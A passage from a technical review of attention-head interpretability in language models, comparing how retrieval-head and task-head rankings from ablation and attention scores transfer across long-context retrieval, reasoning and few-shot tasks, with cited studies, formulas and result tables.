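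The same paper describes "retrieval heads", whose output favours the answer itself, such as "Tokyo", which the model recalls from training. These differ from the long-context retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues, which copy from a passage in the input.

The same lexical task head can do different things in different tasks. One head in layer 16 favours "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. An importance ranking would show only that the head matters for both tasks. Related tasks share many of these heads, but in the bare-prompt experiment, inserting outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not produce the same improvement.

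## Rankings across long-context retrieval tasks

Head rankings for different retrieval tasks agree closely only when the tasks call for the same kind of answer. This is true even though retrieval tasks seem more alike than few-shot tasks, since every retrieval task requires the model to find and use information in its input. The effects of ablation transfer more widely than the rankings do, and removing the top heads for one retrieval task usually hurts performance on others. Most rankings in this area come from attention patterns, and researchers use ablation only to check them.

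### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues count a token as copied by a head if the head's strongest attention falls on that same token in the needle as the model writes it. If $n$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$R_h = \frac{|g_h \cap n|}{|n|}$$

averaged over all the trials. With a needle of ten tokens, a head that copies nine of them scores 0.9. A head that always attends to the needle, but to the token before the one the model is writing, scores 0.

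Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if it scores above 0.1. In the models they tested, about 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero, so the ranking mainly separates a small group of heads from the rest. Some retrieval heads are active whatever the needle contains. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every context, as did 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich".

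The score measures attention, so it can't show that the model needs a head. Wu and colleagues tested whether it does by masking the top heads. About 50 (roughly 5%) were enough to bring every model's needle score below 50. As they masked more heads, the models first gave incomplete answers and then made answers up. This is good evidence that the heads matter as a group, but it doesn't show that the tenth matters more than the fortieth, or that the model can do without the heads that score zero. The evidence is also limited to copying. Gema and colleagues found that the top five heads on this score were dispensable when the question and the passage shared no wording.

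Retrieval heads also mattered on a more realistic task. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about news articles too recent for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases they report. Masking random heads made no significant difference. The loss is much smaller than on the needle test, so the model may answer ordinary questions partly through other heads.

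Retrieval scores correlated strongly between a base model and its variants, such as versions trained further on long texts or for chat (Pearson correlation above 0.8). Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in pretraining. But head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models, so the correlation would likely be near zero even if two families retrieved information in the same way.

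### Removing heads one at a time

A retrieval score can't fall below zero, so it can't identify heads that hurt retrieval. *SEAL* (Lee, Seok and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads by ablation instead. It removed each head of LongChat-7B in turn and tested the model on line retrieval, where the model has to find a number of up to five digits in a long list of labelled lines. Removing some heads raised or lowered accuracy by about 20 points or more. Removing a head in layer 1 raised it the most, and removing one in layer 13 lowered it the most.

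To see whether these effects combine, Lee and colleagues took all the heads whose removal had helped and multiplied their outputs by 0.9. Accuracy on inputs of 31,000 tokens rose from 32% to 56%. Accuracy fell when they did the same to the heads whose removal had hurt. Weakening the harmful heads while strengthening the useful ones worked best.

Some of the largest single-head effects are probably luck, because there were 1,024 heads and the test appears to have been small. The line-retrieval scores in the paper are all multiples of 2%, which fits a test of 50 questions per length. However, the effects were consistent between medium and long inputs, which suggests that not all of them are luck. The harmful heads may also be harmful only when a model is working near its limit. LongChat-7B already gets 98% of lines right at 9,000 tokens, so removing a head could barely improve its score there.

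Lee and colleagues then used gradient descent to learn one multiplier per head from 50 examples of a task. They measured how well multipliers tuned on task A worked on task B:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\sum_\ell (b'_\ell - b_\ell)}{\max_\ell b_\ell - \min_\ell b_\ell}$$

Here $b_\ell$ is the original model's score on task B with inputs of length $\ell$, and $b'_\ell$ is its score with task A's multipliers. Multipliers transferred well between two tasks about finding the most common words in a text, but not from either of these to variable tracking, where the model has to find every variable that holds a given value. Lee and colleagues think the transfer worked because the two tasks share a format. Multipliers aren't importance scores, but the result suggests that the useful balance of heads differs between long-context retrieval tasks.

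A ranking from single ablations transferred better in Bick, Xing and Gu's *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026). They zeroed each of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time, and measured accuracy on a synthetic task, looking up the value that goes with a key in a list of entries such as "scallops:50". They then built versions of the model that kept only the top heads and replaced the rest with state-space components, and trained each version to imitate the original. State-space components compress everything so far into a fixed-size memory. They take little compute to run but are bad at exact lookup.

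| Attention heads kept | Key-value lookup | Extracting facts from web pages (SWDE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 27.7% |
| Top 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% |
| Top 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| Top 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% |
| All 512 (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% |

Ten heads chosen on a toy lookup task closed about 85% of the gap on real web pages. Ten heads also recover 95% of performance on average across five retrieval-heavy tasks, but that average includes the lookup task used to rank the heads. Without it, the figure is 93%, up from 66% with no heads. According to Bick and colleagues, hybrids that place attention at fixed intervals need at least a quarter of the heads to do as well, so the choice of heads seems to matter. Because the other components could adapt during training, the experiment shows that these heads are nearly enough for web extraction, not that the original model depends on them.

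### Answering and citing

*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) compared head scores across three realistic tasks with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In single-hop question answering (MDQA), one paragraph contains the answer. In multi-hop question answering (MuSiQue), the model must combine facts from three documents. In the citation task (SummHay), the model reads a statement and gives the numbers of the two documents that support it, for example "[24][27]".

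Zhao and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' score, with the answer in place of the needle. On the citation task, heads that copy a document's number score highly. Those heads may not be the ones that locate the supporting text, so Zhao and colleagues added an insight score, the share of examples in which a head retrieves at least one token from the supporting passage.

Each pair of tasks was compared using the cosine similarity between their two sets of head scores. The similarity is 1 if the scores are proportional and 0 if no head has a nonzero score on both tasks. Heads with high scores affect it most.

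| Tasks compared | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop and multi-hop answering | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single-hop answering and citation, heads that copy the number | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Multi-hop answering and citation, heads that copy the number | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Single-hop answering and citation, heads that find the passage | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Multi-hop answering and citation, heads that find the passage | 0.28 | 0.20 |
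| The two kinds of citation heads | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Models use nearly the same heads for the two question-answering tasks, even though one needs three facts and the other only one. Both tasks end with the model copying a name or phrase from a passage. Similarity falls when the answer is a document number, especially in Llama, and almost disappears for the heads that find the passage.

These low values should be compared with chance, because scores that are never negative have some similarity even when they are unrelated. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ heads out of $N$ have non-zero scores and their positions are unrelated, the expected cosine similarity is at most $\sqrt{m_A m_B}/N$. In Llama-3-8B, 157 heads scored above zero on single-hop answering and 48 on the insight score, so the similarity expected by chance is at most 0.08. The observed 0.15 is only slightly higher. For the two question-answering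 tasks, the similarity expected by chance is at most 0.14, far below the observed 0.84.

Depth explains part of the difference. The copying heads are mostly in the last two thirds of the layers, while the heads that find the supporting passage are concentrated in the middle. A citation therefore seems to take at least two steps, and a ranking based on a copying score covers only the last one.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each task before scoring it, so some of the difference between tasks may come from the training. The pattern probably isn't specific to one training method, though. They initially fine-tuned only the attention weights, and when they also fine-tuned the feed-forward networks in Llama, the similarities to single-hop answering were 0.85, 0.35 and 0.16. On every task, masking the top-scoring heads hurt performance more than masking random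 ones, but they did not test how masking one task's top heads affected performance on another task.

They also compared each real task with artificial versions of it. Similarity was above 0.66 except for two versions that replaced language with pure symbols: a chain of dictionary lookups and a search through lists of random strings. This is encouraging for needle tests, which are artificial but written in ordinary language.

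Models with similar retrieval heads could still perform differently. A Llama model trained on symbolic key-value lookup scored 0.48 on real single-hop questions, while one trained on the real task scored 0.82. Transplanting the outputs of their shared retrieval heads from the better model into the weaker one raised its score to 0.73, while transplanting random heads raised it only to 0.50. This looks like strong evidence that the shared heads worked less well in the weaker model, but the result depends on how the models were trained. When training also updated the feed-forward networks, the same transplant lowered the score from 0.46 to 0.33.

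### Finding a passage without copying it

A model that paraphrases a passage or reasons from it may never write the passage's words, and a copying score then misses the heads involved. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score the attention that runs from the question to the relevant passages:

$$\mathrm{QR}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} A^h_{t \to j}$$

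Here $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $A^h_{t \to j}$ is head $h$'s attention from token $t$ to token $j$. If an average of 30% of a head's attention from the question tokens goes to the relevant passages, the head scores 0.3. Researchers only need to know which passages are relevant, and the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

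In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by the query-focused score and the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' copying score shared 8 heads, and the top-64 lists shared 32. Random lists of those sizes would share one and four heads on average. Masking the top 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. The query-focused score gave the better ranking for the needle test even though it was computed on 70 questions about long chat histories, while the copying score was computed on the needle test itself.

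Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of the score and the data by using the heads as a search engine. They ranked passages by the attention that 16 chosen heads paid to them and measured how often the right ones came out on top:

| How the 16 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were chosen | Search benchmark (BEIR) | Long chat histories (LongMemEval) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| Copying score, needle test | 43.4 | 81.5 |
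| Query-focused score, needle test | 46.8 | 83.4 |
| Query-focused score, web-search questions | 47.5 | 83.9 |
| Query-focused score, chat histories | 47.1 | 85.6 |

When heads were chosen with the same score, changing the data used to choose them made little difference. Heads chosen on web-search questions were only 1.7 points worse on chat histories than heads chosen on chat histories, and most of the improvement on BEIR came from the score. The chat-history heads were chosen on questions that need one fact, but they also worked on test questions that need several and on a dataset of claims about whole books. This is good evidence that rankings transfer, but it concerns where the heads attend and doesn't test whether the model needs them to answer.

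The query-focused ranking is also stable. Three separate samples of 128 questions produced top-64 lists that shared 50 to 57 heads (78 to 89%) in Llama and Qwen models. That is roughly the most overlap to expect between two retrieval tasks.

Rankings agree somewhat less when the input length changes. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score on six models that read both text and images. Of the top 5% of heads for finding a text needle in 8,000 tokens, 71% were still in the top 5% at 128,000 tokens. Some of this change may be noise, given how much Zhang and colleagues' lists changed from sample to sample. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the heads found at 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on inputs of over 100,000 tokens to 9.1% for text needles and to zero for image needles. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens cut accuracy on short inputs to zero for both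 kinds of needle.

These collapses may overstate how specific the heads are to retrieval. The image task is multiple choice, so a score of zero is worse than guessing. The masked model must often have failed to choose an option, and Li and colleagues report that it sometimes replied that the needed context was missing.

### Different heads for different tokens

Every ranking described so far averages over whole answers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied Wu and colleagues' copying test to each token separately, using random strings as needles. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one token, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The active heads changed quickly from one token to the next, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.28.

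The active heads also differed from the fixed top 20. The average Jaccard similarity between the two sets was 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. When Lin and colleagues extended the fixed list to 100 heads, the similarity in Llama fell to 0.12. They take this as a sign that even a broad fixed list omits most of the active heads.

A set of 13 heads can have a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.13 with a set of 100, even if the larger set contains all of it. The reported value of 0.1236 is near this maximum and means that the two sets shared at least 12.4 heads on average, out of 13.0 active ones. The top 20 contained at least 7 of the 13. The model therefore seems to use different heads from token to token, drawn from a fairly stable pool of about a tenth of its heads. A fixed ranking can identify that pool, but a short top-k list will miss many of the heads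 in use for a given token.

Lin and colleagues also ran the model once at each token to find the active heads, masked them, and ran it again. This did far more damage than masking the same average number of heads from the top of the fixed ranking. The comparison favours the active heads, because the researchers selected them after checking which ones pointed to the token the model was about to write. As they masked more active heads, other heads from the fixed top 20 partly compensated by starting to copy, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

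The pattern was similar on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with heads scored by the share of attention that went to those facts. In a practical test, five heads selected which parts of the context the model could see. Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of answers exactly correct when the five heads were predicted afresh during the answer, against 39.8% when they were fixed. The advantage was under 2 points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better. Using an average ranking to choose useful context therefore usually loses little accuracy.

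### Cross-task ablation on company filings

Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested transfer between retrieval tasks most directly, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026). They built eight fact-extraction tasks from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked heads on each task with a query-focused score. They then removed one task's top heads and measured accuracy on all eight.

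The damage spread broadly across tasks within each model, which suggests that the tasks share a pool of retrieval heads rather than each using a separate set. To check that the heads carry the answer, Anand and colleagues restored their original outputs in the ablated model. This recovered a substantial part, and sometimes nearly all, of the log-probability that the correct answer had lost. Restoring random heads, bottom-ranked heads or other heads from the same layers did not.

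After adjusting for the number of heads removed, pairs of models agreed only weakly on which task's heads do the most damage when removed, with an $R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15 (correlations of about 0.14 to 0.39). They agreed more on which tasks collapse when heads are removed, with an $R^2$ of 0.18 to 0.59 (correlations of about 0.42 to 0.77). Arbitrary head numbering can't explain the weak agreement, because the comparison is between tasks, not individual heads.

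Anand and colleagues conclude that different models extract facts with different populations of heads. Broad transfer could also explain the disagreement between models. If all eight tasks select much the same heads, removing the heads on any of the lists will do similar damage, and the small differences may be mostly noise. The models' agreement on which tasks are fragile might reflect difficulty, since a task that a model barely manages can fail after many kinds of damage. How much an ablation harms a task depends partly on the task, so a large drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed heads are specific to that task.

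### When the evidence is an image

The heads largely persist when an image contains the same information as the text or speech, but less so when the model has to recognise a picture. Wang and colleagues found nearly matching rankings for spoken and displayed numbers, but lower correlations between spoken digits and natural images. They conclude that the kind of thing the model has to find matters more than whether it is presented as an image or as audio. Li and colleagues similarly found that a sentence displayed as an image mostly used the heads for ordinary text. Most retrieval heads also remain after a language model is trained to read images. Of the top 58 in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were already top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B. When Li and colleagues masked all the heads they had found on four needle tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy on questions about long illustrated documents fell from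 48.2% to 5.7%, compared with 32.2% when random heads were masked. Heads that Wang and colleagues selected with natural images transferred less well. On the same kind of document questions, removing them from SALMONN Pro 4B lowered the score by 2.5 points more than removing random heads, while removing the same number of heads shared by spoken and displayed digits lowered it by 10 points more. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, however, the two groups had similar effects, at 5.3 and 5.8 points.

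## From retrieval to reasoning and few-shot prompts

The heads that find facts in a document also matter when a model reasons in writing, because written reasoning involves many small lookups. Whether they matter for few-shot learning is largely untested. A direct test would ablate every head of one model on both a long-context retrieval task and a few-shot task, compare the two rankings, and then remove each task's top heads and test the model on the other task. A brief search found no such study. The test would take about 2,000 evaluations for Llama-3.1-8B, or twice that with a repeat to measure reliability, and long inputs make each evaluation compute-intensive.

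Some studies come close to comparing rankings between different kinds of task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) ablates induction heads and function-vector heads and measures the damage to two forms of in-context learning, few-shot accuracy and the fall in loss over the course of a text. Wang and colleagues compared rankings between retrieval tasks, and Yang and colleagues compared them between few-shot tasks. The evidence connecting different kinds of task is indirect and comes mostly from disabling retrieval heads and testing the model on something else.

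### Written reasoning as repeated lookup

Wu and colleagues masked the retrieval heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tested it on GSM8K, MuSiQue and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. When the model answered directly, masking either the retrieval heads or random heads made little difference. When it reasoned in writing first, masking the retrieval heads lowered its performance significantly. In typical errors, it overlooked important information in the question and made something up instead. They show the scores only in a chart.

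They suggest that a direct answer comes mainly from knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers, while written reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. This is plausible for MMLU but less so for GSM8K, where the numbers appear only in the question. A model of this size rarely solves such problems without writing out the steps, so its direct score may already have been too low to fall much.

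The number of lookups may matter too. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied models that count records scattered through a long text. If each lookup fails independently with probability $\gamma$, the chance of getting all $N$ right is

$$P = (1-\gamma)^N$$

If masking some heads lowers the success rate of one lookup from 99% to 90%, the success rate of a task that needs ten lookups falls from about 90% to 35%. Written reasoning could therefore be much more sensitive than a single lookup to the loss of retrieval heads, even if those heads do the same job in both cases.

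Their experiments also show how models use what they retrieve to reach the final answer. The records were sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", hidden in about 10,000 tokens of essays. With reasoning mode on, a model typically lists the records one by one and then gives the total. After Qwen3-8B had finished its list, the researchers erased the model's internal representations of the original records. It still gave the right total 97% of the time, the same as before. When they erased the list instead, accuracy fell to 1%. In Google's Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy stayed at 70% without the records and fell to 15% without the list. The models needed the document while writing the list, but they got the total from the list.

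Errors can spread in the same way. Ma and colleagues split questions into chains of smaller ones and suppressed the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B at every step. The model's earlier answers were passed on to later steps. Accuracy on the later calculation, inference, logic and decision steps fell to zero. When they suppressed the syntax heads instead, accuracy was 76.92% on inference and 100% on logic and decisions. But this doesn't show that calculation itself needs retrieval heads, because a model that retrieves the wrong number will get the wrong result even if its arithmetic is correct. Some of the question groups also look small, since 76.92% is 10 out of 13.

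### Choosing a letter is also a lookup

Even a direct answer can require retrieval. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) illustrates this with an MMLU question about the device at the centre of a Wi-Fi network. Option B is "Access Point", and the other three are similar terms, such as "Access Port". A model may know from training that the answer is an access point, but to answer with a letter, it has to look up in the prompt which letter goes with that option.

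They traced this lookup in Llama-3.1-8B to two heads in neighbouring layers. The *gather head*, in layer 16, collects the contents of each option at the line break that ends it. The *aggregate head*, in layer 17, attends from the end of the prompt to the four line breaks, mostly to the one for the right option, and passes on what the gather head stored there. Removing either one lowered the model's MMLU score from 66% to about 25%, the same as guessing.

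That collapse occurred in a heavily pruned model. Bick and colleagues had removed the last 14 of its 32 layers and all heads in layers 16 and 17 except these two, so no backup heads in those layers or later ones could take over. The result shows that the two heads can do the task in the pruned model, but not that the full model would fail if either were removed.

The score on six knowledge tests stayed at 39% throughout, which the researchers take as a sign that the heads do not supply knowledge. This is weak evidence, since random guessing would average about 33% on those tests and the pruned model's score had little room to fall. In the full model, they removed each head separately and tested lookups in a list of 20 key-value pairs. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Two heads identified using multiple-choice questions therefore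 also matter for a quite different retrieval task.

If choosing a letter requires retrieval, stored knowledge can't fully explain why Wu and colleagues could mask retrieval heads without harming direct answers. They may have missed the heads that choose letters because their retrieval score credits a head only when the token it attends to most is the one the model is writing. An aggregate head attends to a line break while the model writes "B", so it would get no credit on this question. Mistral may also have had backups for those heads, or it may answer multiple-choice questions in another way. Testing both kinds of ranking on MMLU in the same full model would help separate these explanations.

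### One lookup ranking and several other tasks

Bick and colleagues also ran the nearest thing to a direct test of transfer from retrieval to reasoning. They ranked the heads of full models by removing them one at a time on the key-value task, and then removed the top 10, 20 or 30 and tested the models on other tasks. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and SWDE asks for facts from web pages. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, were:

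| Heads removed | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 45.1 | 90.8 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 37.7 | 87.3 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 79.5 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 29.0 | 74.0 | 64.4 |

Removing 30 heads lowered the model's GSM8K score by 71% but its SWDE score by only 19%, even though SWDE is much more like the task used to rank the heads. Similarity between tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far scores will fall. GSM8K scores may fall more because math problems require more lookups, or because longer answers leave more room for errors of any kind.

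The small loss on the knowledge tests shows that the model still worked in general, but those tests only compare the probabilities of given answers and don't require the model to write anything. The results include no random-head control, so it is hard to say how much of the damage to mathematics is specific to the lookup heads. The starting score on GSM8K is also strangely low compared with the 78.5% that Bair and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, so the way the test was run may have understated the model's ability. A low starting score can't fully explain the damage, because in Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with state-space layers, removing 30 heads cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to 18.4% and lowered the knowledge score by only 3 points.

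The format of a task also affects how much it depends on these heads. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, removing 30 heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 53.6% when the model had to write its answer in a conversation. When the test compared the probabilities of the full answers, accuracy fell only from 54.9% to 47.9%. A head ranking can therefore transfer well or badly to the same questions, depending on the test format.

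Adding a space at the end of the prompt also affected results on the key-value task. Single heads had clear effects with 20 to 30 pairs when there was no space, but similar effects appeared only with much longer lists when the space was added. Bick and colleagues suggest that the space makes the model spread the work over more heads.

The published ranking doesn't show whether the two MMLU heads are among the 30 removed. Neither is in the top 50 heads listed for Llama-3.1-8B, although the text describes the aggregate head as one of the model's two clearly effective heads. The list may belong to a different model, because its head numbers are all below 24, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer. The top five heads for Llama-3.2-3B, which has 24 heads per layer, are also all in the top seven of this list. A labelling mistake would not necessarily affect the ablation results, but it would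 prevent readers from checking which heads the two tasks share.

### Retrieval heads with reasoning on and off

Two tasks can both need retrieval and still use different heads for it. Shan and colleagues ranked heads separately for counting with written reasoning and without it, in the same models. Without reasoning, the model has to take in all the records at once, so they looked for heads that spread their attention widely:

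$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N}$$

Here $M_h$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to the $N$ records, and $e^{H_h}$ is the effective number of records it attends to. With ten records, a head that divides 60% of its attention evenly among them scores 0.6, while a head that puts that 60% on a single record scores 0.06. With reasoning, the model needs one record at a time, so the score is the share of attention on the next record to be listed.

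They then ablated the heads that ranked highest on each score. Without reasoning, removing 32 heads from Qwen3-8B changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. For six heads in Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. With reasoning, removing the top 128 heads in Qwen raised the failure rate for the next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 for random heads. Removing the top six in Gemma raised it by 80 points, compared with 7 for random heads.

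Both kinds of head clearly matter, but the main experiments tested each set only in the mode used to rank it. They don't show whether the model could reason without its direct-answer heads, or answer directly without its reasoning heads. In Gemma, at least one head, in layer 30, ranks in the top six for both modes. Removing it alone cut success at finding the next record from eight in ten to one in ten. The overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the researchers chose from only 56 heads in Gemma, and two unrelated lists of six would share at least one head about half the time.

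Long written answers also break easily when random heads are removed. In the random controls, this raised the rate of wrong final totals by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma, although it rarely stopped either model from finding the next record. These figures come from only ten cases per model, and the heads stayed off from just before the last record in the list to the end of the answer. Even so, they make the lack of a random control in Bick and colleagues' mathematics results a serious gap.

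### From reasoning back to retrieval

Heads ranked on reasoning might also matter for retrieval. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, ranked heads by how much a model's reasoning depends on their ability to attend to much earlier tokens. As a model writes, it keeps a memory of every earlier token for its heads to attend to. To save space, a developer can compress a head's memory to only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64. Unlike ablation, this leaves the head working, so a head that does essential work on nearby tokens could rank low.

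Heads in these models share their memory in small groups, and Du and colleagues gave each group a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{local attention}$$

They tuned the gates by reinforcement learning on 3,000 mathematics problems that the model could already solve. The training rewarded correct answers, while a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. Groups whose gates stayed high count as reasoning heads. For comparison, the researchers used DuoAttention, an existing method that tunes similar gates on a synthetic long-context recall task to find retrieval heads. The two methods rank the same model's heads by similar scores, one on reasoning and the other on retrieval.

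In two of the three models, compressing the memory of the top reasoning heads hurt reasoning much more than compressing the memory of retrieval heads or random heads. In the third, Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, reasoning heads and retrieval heads were about equally sensitive to compression. Compressing retrieval heads mostly led to answers that ran over the length limit, while compressing reasoning heads led to repetition and wrong answers. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning heads are distinct from retrieval heads.

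The type of error doesn't reliably identify which heads the model has lost. DuoAttention preserves the retrieval heads' memory and compresses the other heads instead, but this also tended to produce overlong answers.

The two rankings can also be compared by how well they choose which memory to keep. These are the scores, in per cent, of a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for long reasoning, with 60% of its head groups compressed:

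| Test | Nothing compressed | Top retrieval heads kept | Top reasoning heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| Math500 (harder mathematics) | 83.0 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.6 | 40.4 | 51.8 |
| LongReason (reasoning over long inputs) | 49.3 | 35.3 | 45.3 |

The reasoning ranking did better on every test, but the retrieval ranking still preserved much of the model's ability. With only 40% of the groups compressed, the retrieval ranking kept all four scores within about 2 points of the original. The groups that matter least for recall therefore seem to matter little for reasoning too, similar to how the lowest-ranked heads in OPT-66B were dispensable for several tasks. Comparing these results with those from keeping random groups uncompressed would show how much is due to the ranking.

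LongReason provides some evidence for transfer from reasoning to retrieval. Its inputs run to about 64,000 tokens, while the reasoning ranking came from mathematics problems of at most 8,000 tokens. The reasoning ranking still beat the long-context recall ranking by 10 points, which is more than the noise expected from 400 questions. In Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the advantage was under 3 points and could be due to chance. However, LongReason tests reasoning as well as retrieval, so a plain needle test would be more informative.

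The cross-masking experiment by Ma and colleagues gives a more direct view of direction, although it pairs retrieval with recalling facts from training, not with reasoning as a whole. These are the percentages of answers that stayed close to the original in both models:

| Heads suppressed | Llama-3.1-8B: retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B: recall | Qwen3-8B: retrieval | Qwen3-8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
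| Random | 84.7 | 83.8 | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Recall heads | 75.3 | 38.4 | 71.2 | 30.3 |

In Qwen as in Llama, suppressing the recall heads barely affected retrieval, whereas recall depended on the retrieval heads only in Llama.

In one example, they also suppressed the heads for calculation while the model solved a pair of equations. The model correctly copied the coefficients 27 and 4 from the question but gave their least common multiple as 100 instead of 108. A single example is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with calculation depending on retrieval to supply the numbers, and not the reverse.

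### What this implies for few-shot prompts

None of these experiments isolates few-shot learning, and Bick and colleagues leave open what role gather and aggregate heads play in in-context learning. But if retrieval heads matter for other tasks because those tasks involve lookups, how much these heads matter for few-shot learning should depend on whether the prompt contains the answer.

A key-value list and a few-shot prompt can look almost the same, since both may consist of pairs followed by a query. But the query in a few-shot prompt is usually new, whereas the query for a key-value list is already in the list, so the model only has to find it and copy its value. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction, describing retrieval heads as passing on information from the input without inferring a rule.

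Retrieval heads should therefore matter more when the model can copy its answer from the examples, as when it labels a film review "positive" or "negative". They should matter less when it can't, as when it names capitals or antonyms. Yang and colleagues found that induction heads resemble the heads that recognise a task's labels, which fits this prediction. In OPT-66B, head importance on ReCoRD, whose answers are in the passage, correlates only weakly with head importance on most other tasks. This is also compatible with the prediction, but the correlations come from gradient scores and short inputs.

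Transfer in the other direction, from few-shot prompts to retrieval, seems less likely because a needle test states its task explicitly. If so, removing the top retrieval heads would damage few-shot classification but affect naming capitals less, and removing the top function-vector heads would leave performance on the needle test mostly intact.

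## Heads every task needs and heads one task needs

If removing the heads that find facts in a document also makes the model worse at mathematics, the two tasks may share a procedure, such as looking up numbers in the text. Alternatively, the model may need those heads to produce any sensible output, in which case the damage is not evidence that retrieval and mathematics have anything specific in common. Rankings can agree for either reason, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison with unrelated tasks.

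### Idle heads at the bottom of the ranking

Rankings can also agree because some heads do nothing on either task. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tried 12 ways of identifying inactive heads and checked them by ablating the heads. On average, more than 12% of heads were inactive, and ablating them in specific contexts kept MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original model's. Scores based on the size of a head's output vector identified inactive heads that scores based only on attention missed.

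Suppose that a share $p$ of the heads is idle on both tasks and comes last in both rankings, and that the order is otherwise random. The calculation used earlier for OPT-66B then gives

$$\rho \approx 12 \times (p - p^2) \times 0.5^2 = 3p(1-p)$$

If 12% of heads were idle, Spearman's coefficient would be 0.32, close to the average of 0.34 to 0.36 between tasks in OPT-66B. Idle heads probably don't explain those averages by themselves, because some pairs of tasks had coefficients of about 0.1, which would be hard to reach if the same 12% of heads were idle on every task. Still, two tasks could have a correlation of 0.3 without sharing any working heads.

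This problem mainly affects scores that can't be negative, such as gradient and attention scores. Under ablation, an idle head scores about zero, which puts it between the heads that help performance and the heads that hurt it. If those two groups are about the same size, the idle heads fall in the middle of the ranking and add almost nothing to the correlation.

Heads that every task needs can increase the overlap between tasks' top-five lists while barely changing Spearman's coefficient. Three such heads out of 1,024 would add less than 0.01 to the coefficient, but they could fill three of the top five places on every task's list.

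### Finding five heads among a thousand

Bair and colleagues switched off random groups of heads to look for heads that matter to one ability but not to others. For GSM8K, they ran Llama-3.1-8B 100 times with about 20 of its 1,024 heads off each time. They balanced the groups so that every head was off in about two runs.

Let $y$ be the list of accuracies from the $M$ runs, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. The regression, known as the Lasso, looks for the effect $x_j$ of removing each head:

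$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M} \lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

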